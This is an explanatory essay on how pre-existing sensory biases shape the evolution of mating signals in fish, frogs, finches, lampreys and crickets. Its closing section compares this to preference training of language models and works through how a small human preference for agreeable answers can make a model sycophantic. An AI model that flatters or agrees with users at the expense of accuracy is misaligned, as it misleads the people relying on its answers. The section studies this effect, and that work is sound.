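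Preferences can also disappear within *Xiphophorus*. Female *X. birchmanni*, whose males usually have no swords, prefer their own males to sworded males of other species. Those males differ in more than their swords, so this comparison is less informative than Basolo's experiments with artificial swords. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence of a changed preference in *X. nigrensis*. If one species can lose the preference while its relatives keep it, a female's response today is an imperfect guide to what her ancestors preferred. Testing the other *Priapella* species and more related genera would make the inference about their common ancestor less dependent on one species.

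## Túngara frogs and the limits of comparing species

When Basolo listed her four criteria in 1996, the túngara frog was the only case she knew that met them all. Researchers had measured a bias in the frog's ear, and a related species without the ornament seemed to share both the bias and the preference. Later tests of more species have supported the shared bias much better than the shared preference.

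### A whine, a chuck and two organs in the ear

Male túngara frogs gather at night to call, and females come to choose among them. Every call starts with a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in four-tenths of a second. A female can recognise a male of her species by the whine alone. The male may then add chucks, which last about 30 milliseconds each and contain many tones at once. Males usually leave the chucks out when they call alone, but they add them in a large chorus. Females pick a whine with a chuck over a plain whine about five times out of six.

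A frog's inner ear has one organ that responds to low frequencies, the amphibian papilla, and another that responds to high ones, the basilar papilla. In túngara frogs and their relatives, the basilar papilla does not respond below about 1,500 hertz. The whine is strongest in the amphibian papilla's range, and the chuck adds sound in the basilar papilla's range.

In *Sexual selection for sensory exploitation in the frog Physalaemus pustulosus*, Ryan, Fox and colleagues (1990) used the tuning of the second organ, the basilar papilla, to explain why females prefer lower-pitched chucks. Biologists have since moved the species to the genus *Engystomops*. The basilar papilla is most sensitive at about 2,130 hertz, while the strongest high frequency in a call with a chuck averages about 2,550 hertz. A chuck slightly lower than average should therefore stimulate the organ more.

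Larger males make lower chucks, and females that mate with them tend to have more of their eggs fertilised. The preference for low chucks could therefore have evolved because of this direct benefit. To argue that it came from the ear's tuning instead, Ryan's group needed evidence that the tuning was older than the chuck.

The túngara frog's tuning is similar to that of *E. coloradorum*, a related frog from western Ecuador whose males do not chuck. The basilar papilla of *E. coloradorum* is most sensitive at about 2,230 hertz, and the 100-hertz difference between the species is smaller than the variation among individuals. If the tuning had evolved to pick out males with low chucks, there would be no reason to expect it in a species without chucks. More likely, both species inherited it from a common ancestor.

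This explains which chucks females prefer, but it doesn't show that females preferred calls with chucks before males made them. In 1993 Ryan and Stanley Rand tested that directly by adding three túngara chucks to the call of *E. coloradorum*. Females of that species preferred the altered call to the normal one.

The two species are on opposite sides of the deepest split in the genus, and all the frogs known to make chucks are on the túngara frog's side. If females on both sides prefer chucks, the simplest explanation is that the ancestor of the whole genus already had the preference and that chucks evolved later, on one side only.

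Ryan and Rand also reconstructed the calls of extinct ancestors and played them to female túngara frogs. Later work found that females are strongly biased towards sounds resembling the probable call of a recent ancestor. Some of a female's preferences may therefore be left over from signals that males no longer make, like the residual preference that Basolo considered in platyfish.

### Testing more species

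The 1993 argument relied on the preferences of only two species in the genus. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested three species whose males do not chuck: *E. coloradorum* again, *E. randi*, and a species without a formal name that he called species D.

Ron placed each female between two speakers that took turns playing two versions of the same male's call. The whines were equally loud, but one version ended with a single artificial chuck. He counted a choice when the female came within ten centimetres of a speaker. Nearly all the females approached their own species' call when the alternative was noise, which showed that they could choose in this setting.

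The table combines his results with earlier tests of other frogs, including *Physalaemus enesefae*, a species from outside the genus.

| Females tested | Do their males chuck? | Chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
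| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *P. enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Species D | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The preference was statistically significant only in the two groups whose males chuck. Ron then reconstructed the preference's history on a tree based on mitochondrial DNA. The ancestor of the genus probably lacked the preference, which had about a 0.3 probability of being present. A second method, which treated preference as a percentage, estimated that 53% of the ancestor's females would have chosen the chuck, close to the 50% expected with no preference. Chucks and the preference for them each seemed to have evolved more than once, all within the túngara frog's side of the genus.

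A test for correlated evolution also suggested that the two had evolved together. Ron concluded that this fits Fisher's process or good genes, and that the history Ryan and Rand proposed "unequivocally" lacked support.

### How strong is the evidence against the old history?

Ron's result for *E. coloradorum* contradicts the 1993 experiment, although both used the same population. He suggests that the number of chucks explains the difference. One chuck adds 29% to the energy of the species' call, but three nearly double it, and frogs often prefer calls with more energy.

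A general preference for more energetic calls could still be a receiver bias that chucks exploit. But it would also favour a louder or longer whine, so it would not predict chucks in particular. The first males to chuck may have produced only one chuck per call, and Ron found no sign that a single chuck attracted these females.

The evidence against an ancestral preference is weaker than "unequivocally" suggests. For the main reconstruction, Ron coded each group as having the preference if its result was significant and as lacking it otherwise. With 20 females, at least 15 must choose the chuck for the result to be significant. If 70% of females in a population preferred the chuck, a test of 20 females would miss the preference more than half the time.

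This matters most for *E. petersi*. In the two populations without chucks, 26 of 40 females chose the call with a chuck. If females had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Ron coded this result as no preference, so the chuck and the preference appear to arise together at Yasuní. With his percentage method, he instead estimated a preference of 75% or more in several earlier ancestors on that side of the genus. A weak preference may have existed before chucks evolved at Yasuní, even if the ancestor of the whole genus had none.

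*E. randi*'s apparent dislike of chucks is also uncertain. Ron reports it as significant, but an exact calculation gives a probability of about 6% for a result that uneven. His table gives the túngara frog's preference as 95%, although the counts in it give 86%. If he used the higher figure in the percentage method, the estimates for nearby ancestors would be somewhat too high.

Ron had preference data for about half the species in the genus. To test whether the missing data mattered, he randomly assigned each untested species a preference or no preference, and repeated this 20 times. The result for the ancestor of the genus became ambiguous every time, with an average probability of 0.485. This procedure gives the preference to a larger share of untested species than Ron found among tested ones, so it is biased towards the older hypothesis. It still shows that his conclusion depends partly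 on species that no one had tested.

Ron also reran the analysis using the 1993 result for *E. coloradorum*, and an ancestral preference still lacked support. The conclusion therefore depends less on the conflict between the two experiments than on the results for the other species, particularly *E. randi*, species D and *P. enesefae*, in which fewer than half the females chose the chuck.

### An old ear and a newer preference

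The ear measurements lead to a different conclusion from the choice tests. Ron lists Walter Wilczynski's measurements of the basilar papilla's best frequency in six species. Wilczynski was also one of the researchers on the 1990 study. In five of the species, including *P. enesefae*, the best frequency is between about 2,130 and 2,260 hertz. In *E. randi*, it is about 2,550 hertz. This supports the 1990 claim that the tuning is older than the chuck.

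But these species have similar ears and respond very differently to chucks. The túngara frog and *P. enesefae* differ in tuning by only 24 hertz, yet 86% of túngara females chose the chuck, compared with 44% of *P. enesefae* females. The tuning may explain why a female who likes chucks prefers low ones, but it doesn't explain why she likes chucks at all, so the brain must also affect the choice.

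Ron also tested the idea that females like chucks because plain calls leave the basilar papilla mostly unused. If so, calls with chucks should have more of their energy above 1,500 hertz. He found no significant difference. The Yasuní frogs' calls, which have chucks, had 13% of their energy above that level, while the calls of *E. coloradorum*, which have no chucks, had 38%.

Males of *E. coloradorum* and several related species sometimes end their calls with a high-pitched suffix that partly resembles a chuck. Ron chose calls with the suffix for these measurements but left it out of the calls he played to females. The high figure for *E. coloradorum* therefore does not apply to the plain calls he used in his choice tests.

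The suffix also makes the original comparison less clear, because *E. coloradorum* is not simply a species whose males only whine. Ron gives reasons for not counting the suffix as a chuck, such as the chuck's sudden increase in loudness. But as with swords, the reconstructed history depends on whether researchers count a similar trait as the ornament.

Since Ron's study, authors have continued to use the frogs as an example of sensory exploitation, but they don't always mean the same claim. Sridhar (2017) introduces an interview with Ryan, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, by describing an existing bias towards lower-pitched calls, which the ear measurements still support. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* says that females across the frogs' genus prefer complex calls whether or not their males make them, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Ron's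 results.

### How fast change hides the order

Ron treats the match between chucks and preferences as evidence that the two evolved together. But sensory exploitation can leave the same match. In 1998 John Endler and Basolo compared the patterns that different accounts of mate choice should leave on a family tree. Recognising exploitation from such a pattern depends on four assumptions:

1. Male traits evolve faster than female preferences.
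2. Preferences affect the evolution of traits more than traits affect the evolution of preferences.
3. Each rate of change is even across the whole tree.
4. At least one species splits off between each change in preference and the change in the trait that follows it.

An example shows why the fourth assumption matters. Imagine a lineage that leads to a living species, D, and gives off three other species along the way:

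| Millions of years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Species A splits off |
| 5 | Females evolve a preference |
| 4 | Species B splits off |
| 3 | Males evolve the ornament |
| 2 | Species C splits off |

If nothing else changes, species A has neither the preference nor the ornament, B has only the preference, and C and D have both. We can tell from species B that the preference came first.

If the ornament had instead evolved 4.5 million years ago, before B split off, B, C and D would have both the ornament and the preference, and A would have neither. The living species would look the same if the ornament had evolved half a million years before the preference, or if the two had evolved together. Testing more females of these four species could not show which of the three histories was correct. The same problem would arise in the original history if B had died out.

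The stronger a bias is, the faster a mutation that satisfies it should spread. Very effective exploitation may therefore leave little evidence of whether the preference or the signal evolved first.

For the Yasuní frogs, Ron's main reconstruction places chucks and the preference for them on the same branch, so it cannot show which came first. Ron recognises that exploitation can produce this pattern. He objects to Ryan and Rand's particular history, which put the two changes on widely separated branches. His results are much stronger evidence against that history than against exploitation in general.

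The other assumptions can fail too. A signal may change the preference that favoured it, for example if females that respond to it choose worse mates and selection weakens their response. Rates of evolution may also vary between parts of the tree. Ron calls the túngara frog's side of the genus a "hot spot" for new chucks and preferences, which suggests that change was faster there than elsewhere. A model that assumes even rates could then give a wrong estimate for the ancestor of the genus.

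### What a complete test needs

Even when a comparison shows whether the preference or the signal evolved first, part of the hypothesis remains untested. In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis pointed out that biologists used sensory bias to explain two different things, the form of male signals and the origin of female preferences. A preference that is older than a signal may help explain the signal, but the origin of the preference is still unknown.

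Under the second explanation, a preference is a by-product of natural selection on the senses for some other use, such as finding food. To test this, researchers would need to show that some of the same genes affect both the preference and that use, so that selection on one changes the other. They would also need to show that selection on that use has been strong enough to shape the preference despite any selection through mating. A family tree cannot show either. Fuller's simulations of feeding and mating suggest that researchers should not take the shared genetic effects for granted.

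The tuning of the túngara frog's ear is older than the chuck, but its age does not show that natural selection outside courtship produced it. Frogs' ears tend to match the main frequencies of their own species' calls, and the basilar papilla may have evolved its tuning because it helped females hear earlier males, whose calls also contained high frequencies. In that case, the tuning would still be a pre-existing bias with respect to the chuck, but it would not support the claim that mating preferences are by-products of feeding or avoiding predators.

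### White dots and hungry finches

Ayumi Mizuno and Masayo Soma compared species of estrildid finches, a family that includes the zebra finch, to look for a bias connected with food. About a quarter of the 134 species have white dots on their plumage, often in both sexes, and an earlier reconstruction suggested that the family's common ancestor had none. All the species eat seeds, and some also eat small, round, whitish insects. Mizuno and Soma proposed that finches looked for white dots when searching for food before any evolved dotted feathers.

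*Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* tested 95 birds of 12 species. Each bird spent an hour in a cage with two printed patterns, one of white dots and one of white stripes, and the researchers counted how often it looked at each. They tested the birds without food on the first day and with food on the second.

Hungry birds directed about 61.5% of their looks at the dots, with a 95% interval from 50.7% to 70.3%. When food was available, the figure was 56.1%, not significantly different from half. Neither dotted plumage nor a diet that included termites had a significant effect on the preference. We would expect this if the preference were old and shared, because a preference that had evolved along with dotted feathers should be stronger in species that have them.

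The evidence that hunger strengthens the preference is weaker. The intervals for the two days overlap widely, and when the researchers left out three species represented by only one sex, the preference was significant on both days. In addition, every bird was hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so the patterns were newer to the birds when they were hungry. Testing half the birds in the opposite order would have separated hunger from novelty.

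The researchers put the probability that the common ancestor had the preference at 62.2% when hungry and 52.0% when fed. Neither figure is much better than a coin toss. Several species contributed only a few birds, while star finches and Java sparrows made up almost half the sample.

The birds had also lived behind wire bars and eaten round seeds, so experience may have affected which pattern they looked at. The study makes an old visual bias plausible, but it used printed dots and did not test whether the bias affects how finches respond to each other, including whether they choose dotted mates or companions.

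## What happens to receivers that are exploited

A female that responds to a signal because of an older bias may end up worse off, unaffected or better off. Male lyrebirds, for example, imitate alarm calls, which Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) describe as a way to stop females from leaving the courtship area. A female that stays too long may lose time, or may mate with a male she would otherwise have left. She is unaffected if a bright patch only leads her to one of two equally good males, and she benefits if a call leads her to a mate before a predator finds her.

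One signal can have several of these effects, so whether it harms receivers overall depends on the sum of those effects and on what the receivers are compared with. Suppose a conspicuous signal draws predators to mating pairs. Females might all be safer if the signal had never evolved, but a female that ignores it now could take much longer to find a mate. Selection would then favour females that respond to the signal, even though it has made females worse off.

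### Why exploitation might be costly at first

In traditional models of mate choice, choosing partners raises the average fitness (number of descendants) of both sexes. In *Perspective: sexual conflict and sexual selection*, Pizzari and Snook contrast these models with newer work in which a tactic that benefits one sex harms the other.

Arnqvist (2006), in *Sensory exploitation and sexual conflict*, argued that exploitation probably often begins with such harm. How often a female approaches food depends on her need to eat, which has little to do with when, how often or with whom she should mate. If a male can trigger the same approach, some of the resulting matings will probably not benefit her. Arnqvist also expected resistance to have a disadvantage, because a female that weakens her response makes it less useful for its original purpose. He concluded that conflict between the sexes plays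 an important but perhaps temporary role in how signals develop once exploitation has begun.

The argument is plausible, but Arnqvist acknowledged that biologists had very little direct evidence about the cost of being exploited or of resisting. The cases biologists have studied may also make exploitation look more harmful than it usually is. Fissette and colleagues point out that most research on perceptual biases concerns signals that imitate food or predators. A female learns nothing about where to feed from a false food item, so we would most expect a cost in these cases. A fiddler crab's sand hood may help a female because it leads her to real shelter.

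### Chase-away selection

In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice proposed that harm to females could itself make male signals more extreme. They called this chase-away selection, and it works like this:

1. Males evolve a trait that fits an existing bias and attracts females.
2. Females that respond mate too often, at bad times or with poor males, and leave fewer descendants.
3. Females that need a stronger stimulus before they respond do better, so resistance spreads.
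4. The original trait now attracts few females, which gives males with a stronger version an advantage.

The stronger ornament harms females again, and the cycle repeats. The ornament grows because females are becoming harder to attract, whereas in Fisher's process it grows because their preference for it strengthens.

Biologists can test for this difference by showing the same modest ornament to females of several species. Females whose own males have the most extreme ornaments should respond least. A weaker response alone, however, doesn't show that responding ever harmed females. For example, the preference for swords differs in strength between green swordtails and *Priapella*, but that difference doesn't establish whether responding to swords was ever harmful.

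Experiments with fruit flies support the later steps. Fruit flies normally mate with several partners, but Holland and Rice (1999), in *Experimental removal of sexual selection reverses intersexual antagonistic coevolution*, bred two populations in which each female had a single male, assigned at random. A male could leave more offspring only if his one partner did. Males evolved to harm their mates less, females lost some of their resistance to harm, and the populations reproduced more successfully than promiscuous ones. These results are good evidence that the sexes had been evolving against each other. But much of the harm in fruit flies comes from persistent courtship and substances in the semen, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ornaments that fit a sensory bias start this kind of coevolution.

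Crickets provide evidence from closer to the beginning of the process. A male decorated cricket gives the female a jelly-like meal with his sperm, whereas male house crickets give none. Female house crickets took significantly longer to mate again when researchers let them eat this gift. Female decorated crickets mated again just as readily whether or not they had eaten it. The gift may contain substances that suppress mating, and female decorated crickets may have evolved resistance to them. Chase-away predicts this pattern, but a comparison of two species can't rule out that some other difference between them explains it.

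Theory suggests that the contest will not always escalate. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005) concluded that arms races and lower female fitness are more likely when the female's sensory trait is under strong natural selection for other functions. If females used the sense for nothing else, they could become indifferent to the signal, and males would gain nothing from a stronger one. If females also need the sense to find food, indifference would harm their foraging too much, so they remain open to exploitation.

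A female may also be able to adjust her response depending on what a male does. In McLeod and Day's *Female plasticity tends to reduce sexual conflict*, this flexibility generally reduced conflict and made runaway escalation less likely. Evidence for chase-away does not exclude the older explanations. Kokko, Brooks and colleagues (2003) criticised biologists for testing direct benefits, indirect benefits, sensory drive and chase-away as if only one could be true.

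### Why resistance is difficult

A water mite that stopped responding to copepod-like trembling would avoid clutching males, but it would also go hungry. Resistance can therefore be worse for the receiver than exploitation, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a female fish meets 40 prey and 10 males a day, and the males' ornaments look like prey. Each prey she catches gains her 1 unit of energy, and each strike at a male loses her 1.5 units through effort and missed feeding time.

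| How she responds | Prey caught | Males struck | Net energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at everything | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Strikes only at stronger stimuli | 20 | 2 | 17 |
| Tells most prey from males | 38 | 2 | 35 |

The female that demands a stronger stimulus avoids eight strikes at males, which saves her 12 units, but she misses 20 prey. She would do better than the undiscriminating female only if each of those strikes lost her more than 2.5 units (20 ÷ 8). The female that can tell males from prey avoids the same eight strikes and misses only 2 prey, so she would do better than the undiscriminating female if each strike lost her more than 0.25 units (2 ÷ 8).

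The table probably understates how much a female loses by raising her threshold. An ornament that exaggerates the features of prey is a stronger stimulus than the prey itself, so a higher threshold would make her miss real food before it made her ignore males. Selection should therefore favour telling ornaments from prey, provided that the female's eyes and brain can detect some difference.

Real receivers may not weigh gains and losses as evenly as this calculation does. *Bees attend primarily to costs, not benefits, to avoid exploitation* (2025), a preprint, tested bumblebees on plants whose female flowers offer no reward but imitate the male flowers. It varied the cost of visiting the wrong flower and the benefit of visiting the right one, and reports that the cost mattered more. Bees can change their behaviour within a lifetime, so they can resist a trap without their species having to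 evolve.

### Tails that look like larvae

The best-known case of a species telling prey from males comes from the goodeids, small fish from central Mexico that bear live young. In several species, the male's tail ends in a yellow band that quivers like a damselfly larva as he swims. The band may have evolved at least six times. Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005) tested six species in *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*. Males had conspicuous bands in three of the species, a faint band in one, and no band in the other two.

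In all six species, females spent more time near a male with a conspicuous band than near one with a plainer tail. In the species with faint or missing bands, the researchers painted the band on with nail varnish. One of the species without bands, *Characodon audax*, belongs to the branch that split earliest from the rest of the group, which suggests the preference is older than the band.

The researchers tested feeding separately. They left fish without food for a day and then showed them two live fish in boxes with only their tails sticking out, while a motor rocked the boxes. Fish from species without a conspicuous band bit at the banded tail, while those from banded species rarely or never did. In another test, *C. audax* had a choice between a banded tail and a real damselfly larva of the same length as the band. It attacked the tail first, as expected if the band is a supernormal version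 of the larva.

Across the six species, fish treated a band less as food when the males of their species had more elaborate bands. Females' attraction to males with bands did not decline in the same way. Chase-away in its simplest form predicts that females will become harder to attract as mates, but here their feeding response weakened instead. It weakened in males too, although the band does not attract them as mates. Wasted bites may therefore have driven much of the change, regardless of how the band affected females' choice of mate.

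Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, later showed that females fed less efficiently after exposure to the ornament when they were looking for food that resembled it. The cost was greater in some species than in others. The study provided the kind of direct evidence that Arnqvist had found lacking, at least for feeding.

It is less clear how the fish escaped the sensory trap. They may have learned or evolved to tell a band from a larva, or may need a stronger stimulus before they bite. *Xenotoca variata* did not bite at its own species' bands but did bite at the more conspicuous bands of other species, which suggests a higher threshold. The escape is also incomplete. In pilot trials, *Ameca splendens*, which has one of the most elaborate bands, often bit at a band when a larva was nearby.

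Macías Garcia and Ramirez argue that the band has become an honest signal of a male's condition because displaying it harms the male. Male *A. splendens* from outdoor ponds had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres from the band, about an eighth of its area. Females, which lack the band, had lost an average of 1.6 square millimetres from the same part of the tail. When the researchers clipped the tails of 12 males, those that regrew more tissue lost more weight. Stuart-Fox (2005) wrote in *Deception and the origin of honest signals* that the work raised the "intriguing possibility" that cheats can become honest.

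This possibility has not yet been demonstrated. A band that harms its bearer is informative only if males in good condition can maintain a better one than males in poor condition. The study did not measure this, or whether females that chose males with brighter bands had more or healthier young. The harm also may not last. The ponds apparently held only *A. splendens*, so the bites presumably came from other fish of the same species mistaking tails for food. If the fish became better at avoiding that mistake, displaying a band would harm a male less and reveal less about him.

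### A lamprey pheromone that became reliable

Adult sea lampreys migrating to spawn find suitable streams partly by the smell of the larvae living there. The smell includes a bile acid called 3kPZS. After several weeks in the stream, males mature and build nests. They then release large amounts of 3kPZS from their gills, and females ready to spawn follow it to them. Other lamprey species have 3kPZS in their larval odour but don't use it as a male pheromone. This suggests that the response to larvae is older and that males evolved to exploit it.

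Confusing the two sources would reduce a female's chance of mating, because she has at most about a week to spawn before she dies. Larvae live just downstream of the nests and sometimes among them. A closely related compound, PZS, helps her avoid larvae. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, whereas males release far more 3kPZS. She loses her preference for a mixture when it contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS.

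*Female sea lamprey shift orientation toward a conspecific chemical cue* (2015) argued that a female's responses in the two settings may come to differ if responding the same way in both lowers her fitness. Fissette and colleagues tested whether migrating females, which are not yet ready to spawn, also distinguish males from larvae. They released tagged females at night in a Michigan river, below an island that splits the channel in two, and pumped odours into the branches. Mixtures with the larval ratio of 3kPZS to PZS (1 to 10) and the male ratio (100 to 1) both attracted the females. When one mixture was pumped into each branch, the females showed no significant preference.

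The lamprey evidence therefore suggests that females changed how they respond when looking for mates but kept the older response during migration. Fissette and colleagues give two reasons why migrating females had little to gain from changing. These females cannot spawn yet, so a male cannot trick them into a bad mating. His smell may also still lead them to a stream where lampreys can breed. By contrast, a goodeid gets no food when it mistakes a tail for a larva.

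The finding of no preference is tentative because only 31 females entered either branch in the direct comparison. In a simple count, at least 22 would have had to choose the same mixture for the difference to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Migrating females did prefer the complete smell of larvae to that of males. Fissette and colleagues attribute this to other attractive substances in the larval smell, but acknowledge that females might recognise males by a compound that the experiment did not test.

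"Reliable" also has a weaker meaning here than "honest" has for the goodeids. The lamprey's pheromone reliably leads a female to a mature male at a nest. She can benefit from that even if the pheromone carries no information about whether he is a better mate than his neighbour.

### Whether a preference fades without a cost

Even if exploitation does not harm females, their preference might still become stronger or weaker as males evolve. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* modeled this without any direct harm or benefit from being choosier, and found that genes for a weaker preference did not spread in any version of the model tested.

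Females in the model prefer the males that stand out, which are blue in one habitat and yellow in another. When adults mix freely between habitats, choosy females mate with blue males in one place and yellow males in another, so a gene for choosiness never stays with one colour for long. Stronger preferences spread in only one arrangement, where fewer than half of the young moved between habitats, so genes for choosiness and colour stayed together. In that arrangement, a gene for a weaker preference became associated with the less successful colour and disappeared.

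A bias that males have begun to exploit should therefore persist unless something else acts on it. If the females of a species have lost an ancestral preference, possible causes include reduced fitness from responding, a change in how they use the sense in other contexts, and chance. The model left out all three, so it does not contradict chase-away. It does make the reduced fitness in the second step of chase-away more important, because the success of attractive males would not weaken the preference by itself.

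### Songs that females accept but do not prefer

Difficulty finding a mate can also make females less choosy. A female that accepts only one kind of male may search for a long time, and where such males are rare she may never find one. Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals*, studied this in Pacific field crickets, which reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly tracks singing males and deposits larvae that burrow in and eat them. Silent males appeared there about twenty years ago, and males with new, quieter songs, including a purr and a rattle, have appeared since.

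Welsh and colleagues placed females one metre from a speaker and recorded whether they walked towards each song. Among wild-caught females, 46.6% of those from Hawaii approached the rattle, compared with 5.4% of those from Australia, where neither the fly nor the new songs occur. A rattling male would probably have attracted very few mates in Australia.

Females still preferred the ordinary song to the rattle. Hawaiian females approached songs more readily overall, but by the study's measures they preferred the ordinary song more strongly than females elsewhere did. They were "relaxed" only in the sense that they were more willing to respond. The rattle is not a good example of sensory exploitation, because females had no bias in its favour. It could spread because it helps protect males from the fly and enough females accept it.

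When the researchers raised crickets from all three regions in silence, the regional differences disappeared. Females from Australia and French Polynesia became much more responsive, while Hawaiian females responded strongly under either condition. Females from one Hawaiian site did not become choosier when raised with songs. Welsh and colleagues suggest that the crickets' ancestors adjusted their choosiness to their surroundings, such as how many males they could hear, and that the Hawaiian populations lost this flexibility. Mating experience may also have contributed, because the laboratory females were all virgins and most of the wild ones probably were not.

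The tests took place after the rattle had evolved, so the females' responsiveness might result from living among rattling males. But rattling males live at only one of the two Hawaiian sites, and the researchers found no sign that females there responded to the rattle more than females at the other site. This makes it more likely that the responsiveness came first.

Females in every region approached the purr no more often than they approached a silent speaker, so relaxed preferences do not explain it. Using measurements of the crickets' hearing, the researchers estimated that a female could hear the purr from less than 10 centimetres away, compared with about 24 metres for the ordinary song. She may have to walk around until she meets a purring male, and Hawaiian females did walk farther than Australian females when the speaker was silent.

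## How training on human judgements selects AI outputs

Female animals influence which male traits spread by responding to some males more than to others. People influence what AI systems write in a somewhat similar way. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one word or part of a word at a time. It selects each one partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways. Developers ask people which answers they like better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

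Developers train models on human judgements because people generally like answers that are correct and useful. But people may also like answers that agree with them, so this training could increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, and then on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that these examples come from people or from existing models. Preference training comes next, and a typical version works like this:

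1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person compares the answers and chooses the better one. People do this for many thousands of prompts.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, or reward, which is higher for the kinds of answer that people tend to choose.
4. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

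In the last step, the reward model judges outputs in place of people because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. Developers often combine its score with other scores, such as those for correctness or safety. Sometimes another AI model makes the comparisons in step 2.

To turn people's choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula from 1952 called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, the chance that a person chooses A over B is

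1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it.

A second formula describes step 4. If training pursued reward alone, the model might drift into strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore also penalise it for moving far from its original probabilities. The best possible compromise gives each answer a new probability proportional to

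original probability × exp(r / β)

"Proportional" means we work this out for every possible answer, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so the smaller it is, the further the reward can move the model from how it started.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a model gives flattering answers 10% of the time and plain answers otherwise, and judges choose the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. The odds in favour of flattery are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reward gap that produces those odds is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405.

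With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model will flatter by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. Those odds were 1 to 9, or 0.111, and they become about 6.4. The model now flatters in 6.4 out of every 7.4 answers, or about 87% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
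| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

The judges chose the plain answer 40% of the time, but with β = 0.1 the trained model gives it only 13% of the time. This kind of training favours whichever type of answer scores higher, as far as the penalty allows, rather than matching how often people choose each type.

The example assumes that all flattering answers have one reward and all plain answers another, and that judges have the same bias on every prompt. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the judges' choices perfectly and that training finds the best possible compromise. Real training is approximate, and rewards vary a lot between answers of the same type.

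That variation can reverse the result. Suppose nine out of ten plain answers lose to flattery 60 to 40, but the tenth is so clear that judges choose it 99% of the time. Flattering answers still win 54% of all comparisons, but the tenth plain answer has a reward about 4.6 higher than theirs, so training with β = 0.1 would make the model give it almost every time. A rare but extremely appealing kind of flattery could come to dominate the model's answers in the same way.

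Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. If training optimises a given reward perfectly, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the original model's answers with that behaviour have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than its answers without it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) This amounts to comparing average rewards when training is gentle, but a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can decide the outcome when training is strong.

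The effect of training also depends on how often the model flattered to begin with. Training that raised flattery from 10% of answers to 87% would raise it from 1 in 1,000 answers to only about 5%. If the model never flattered, training would have nothing to increase.

### Do people choose answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of the comparisons released by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had the language model GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more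 than about 6 percentage points.

Users are often right, so this doesn't show that people reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgements about inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The table compares the answers people chose with those they rejected in three datasets. The last column, which leaves out ties, is calculated from the others.

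| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and point out that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They think this undermines the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But a weak preference in the data need not have a weak effect. In the first two datasets, the preference is almost exactly as large as in the worked example, where it had a large effect. By the same calculation, even the preference in Community Alignment would raise agreement from 10% to about 23%. These figures are not predictions, since the more agreeable answer may have won for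 other reasons and the researchers did not train a model on the data.

The datasets disagree most when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships in Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who do this reward agreement more because they share the mistake in the question. The datasets differ in too many other ways to test that idea.

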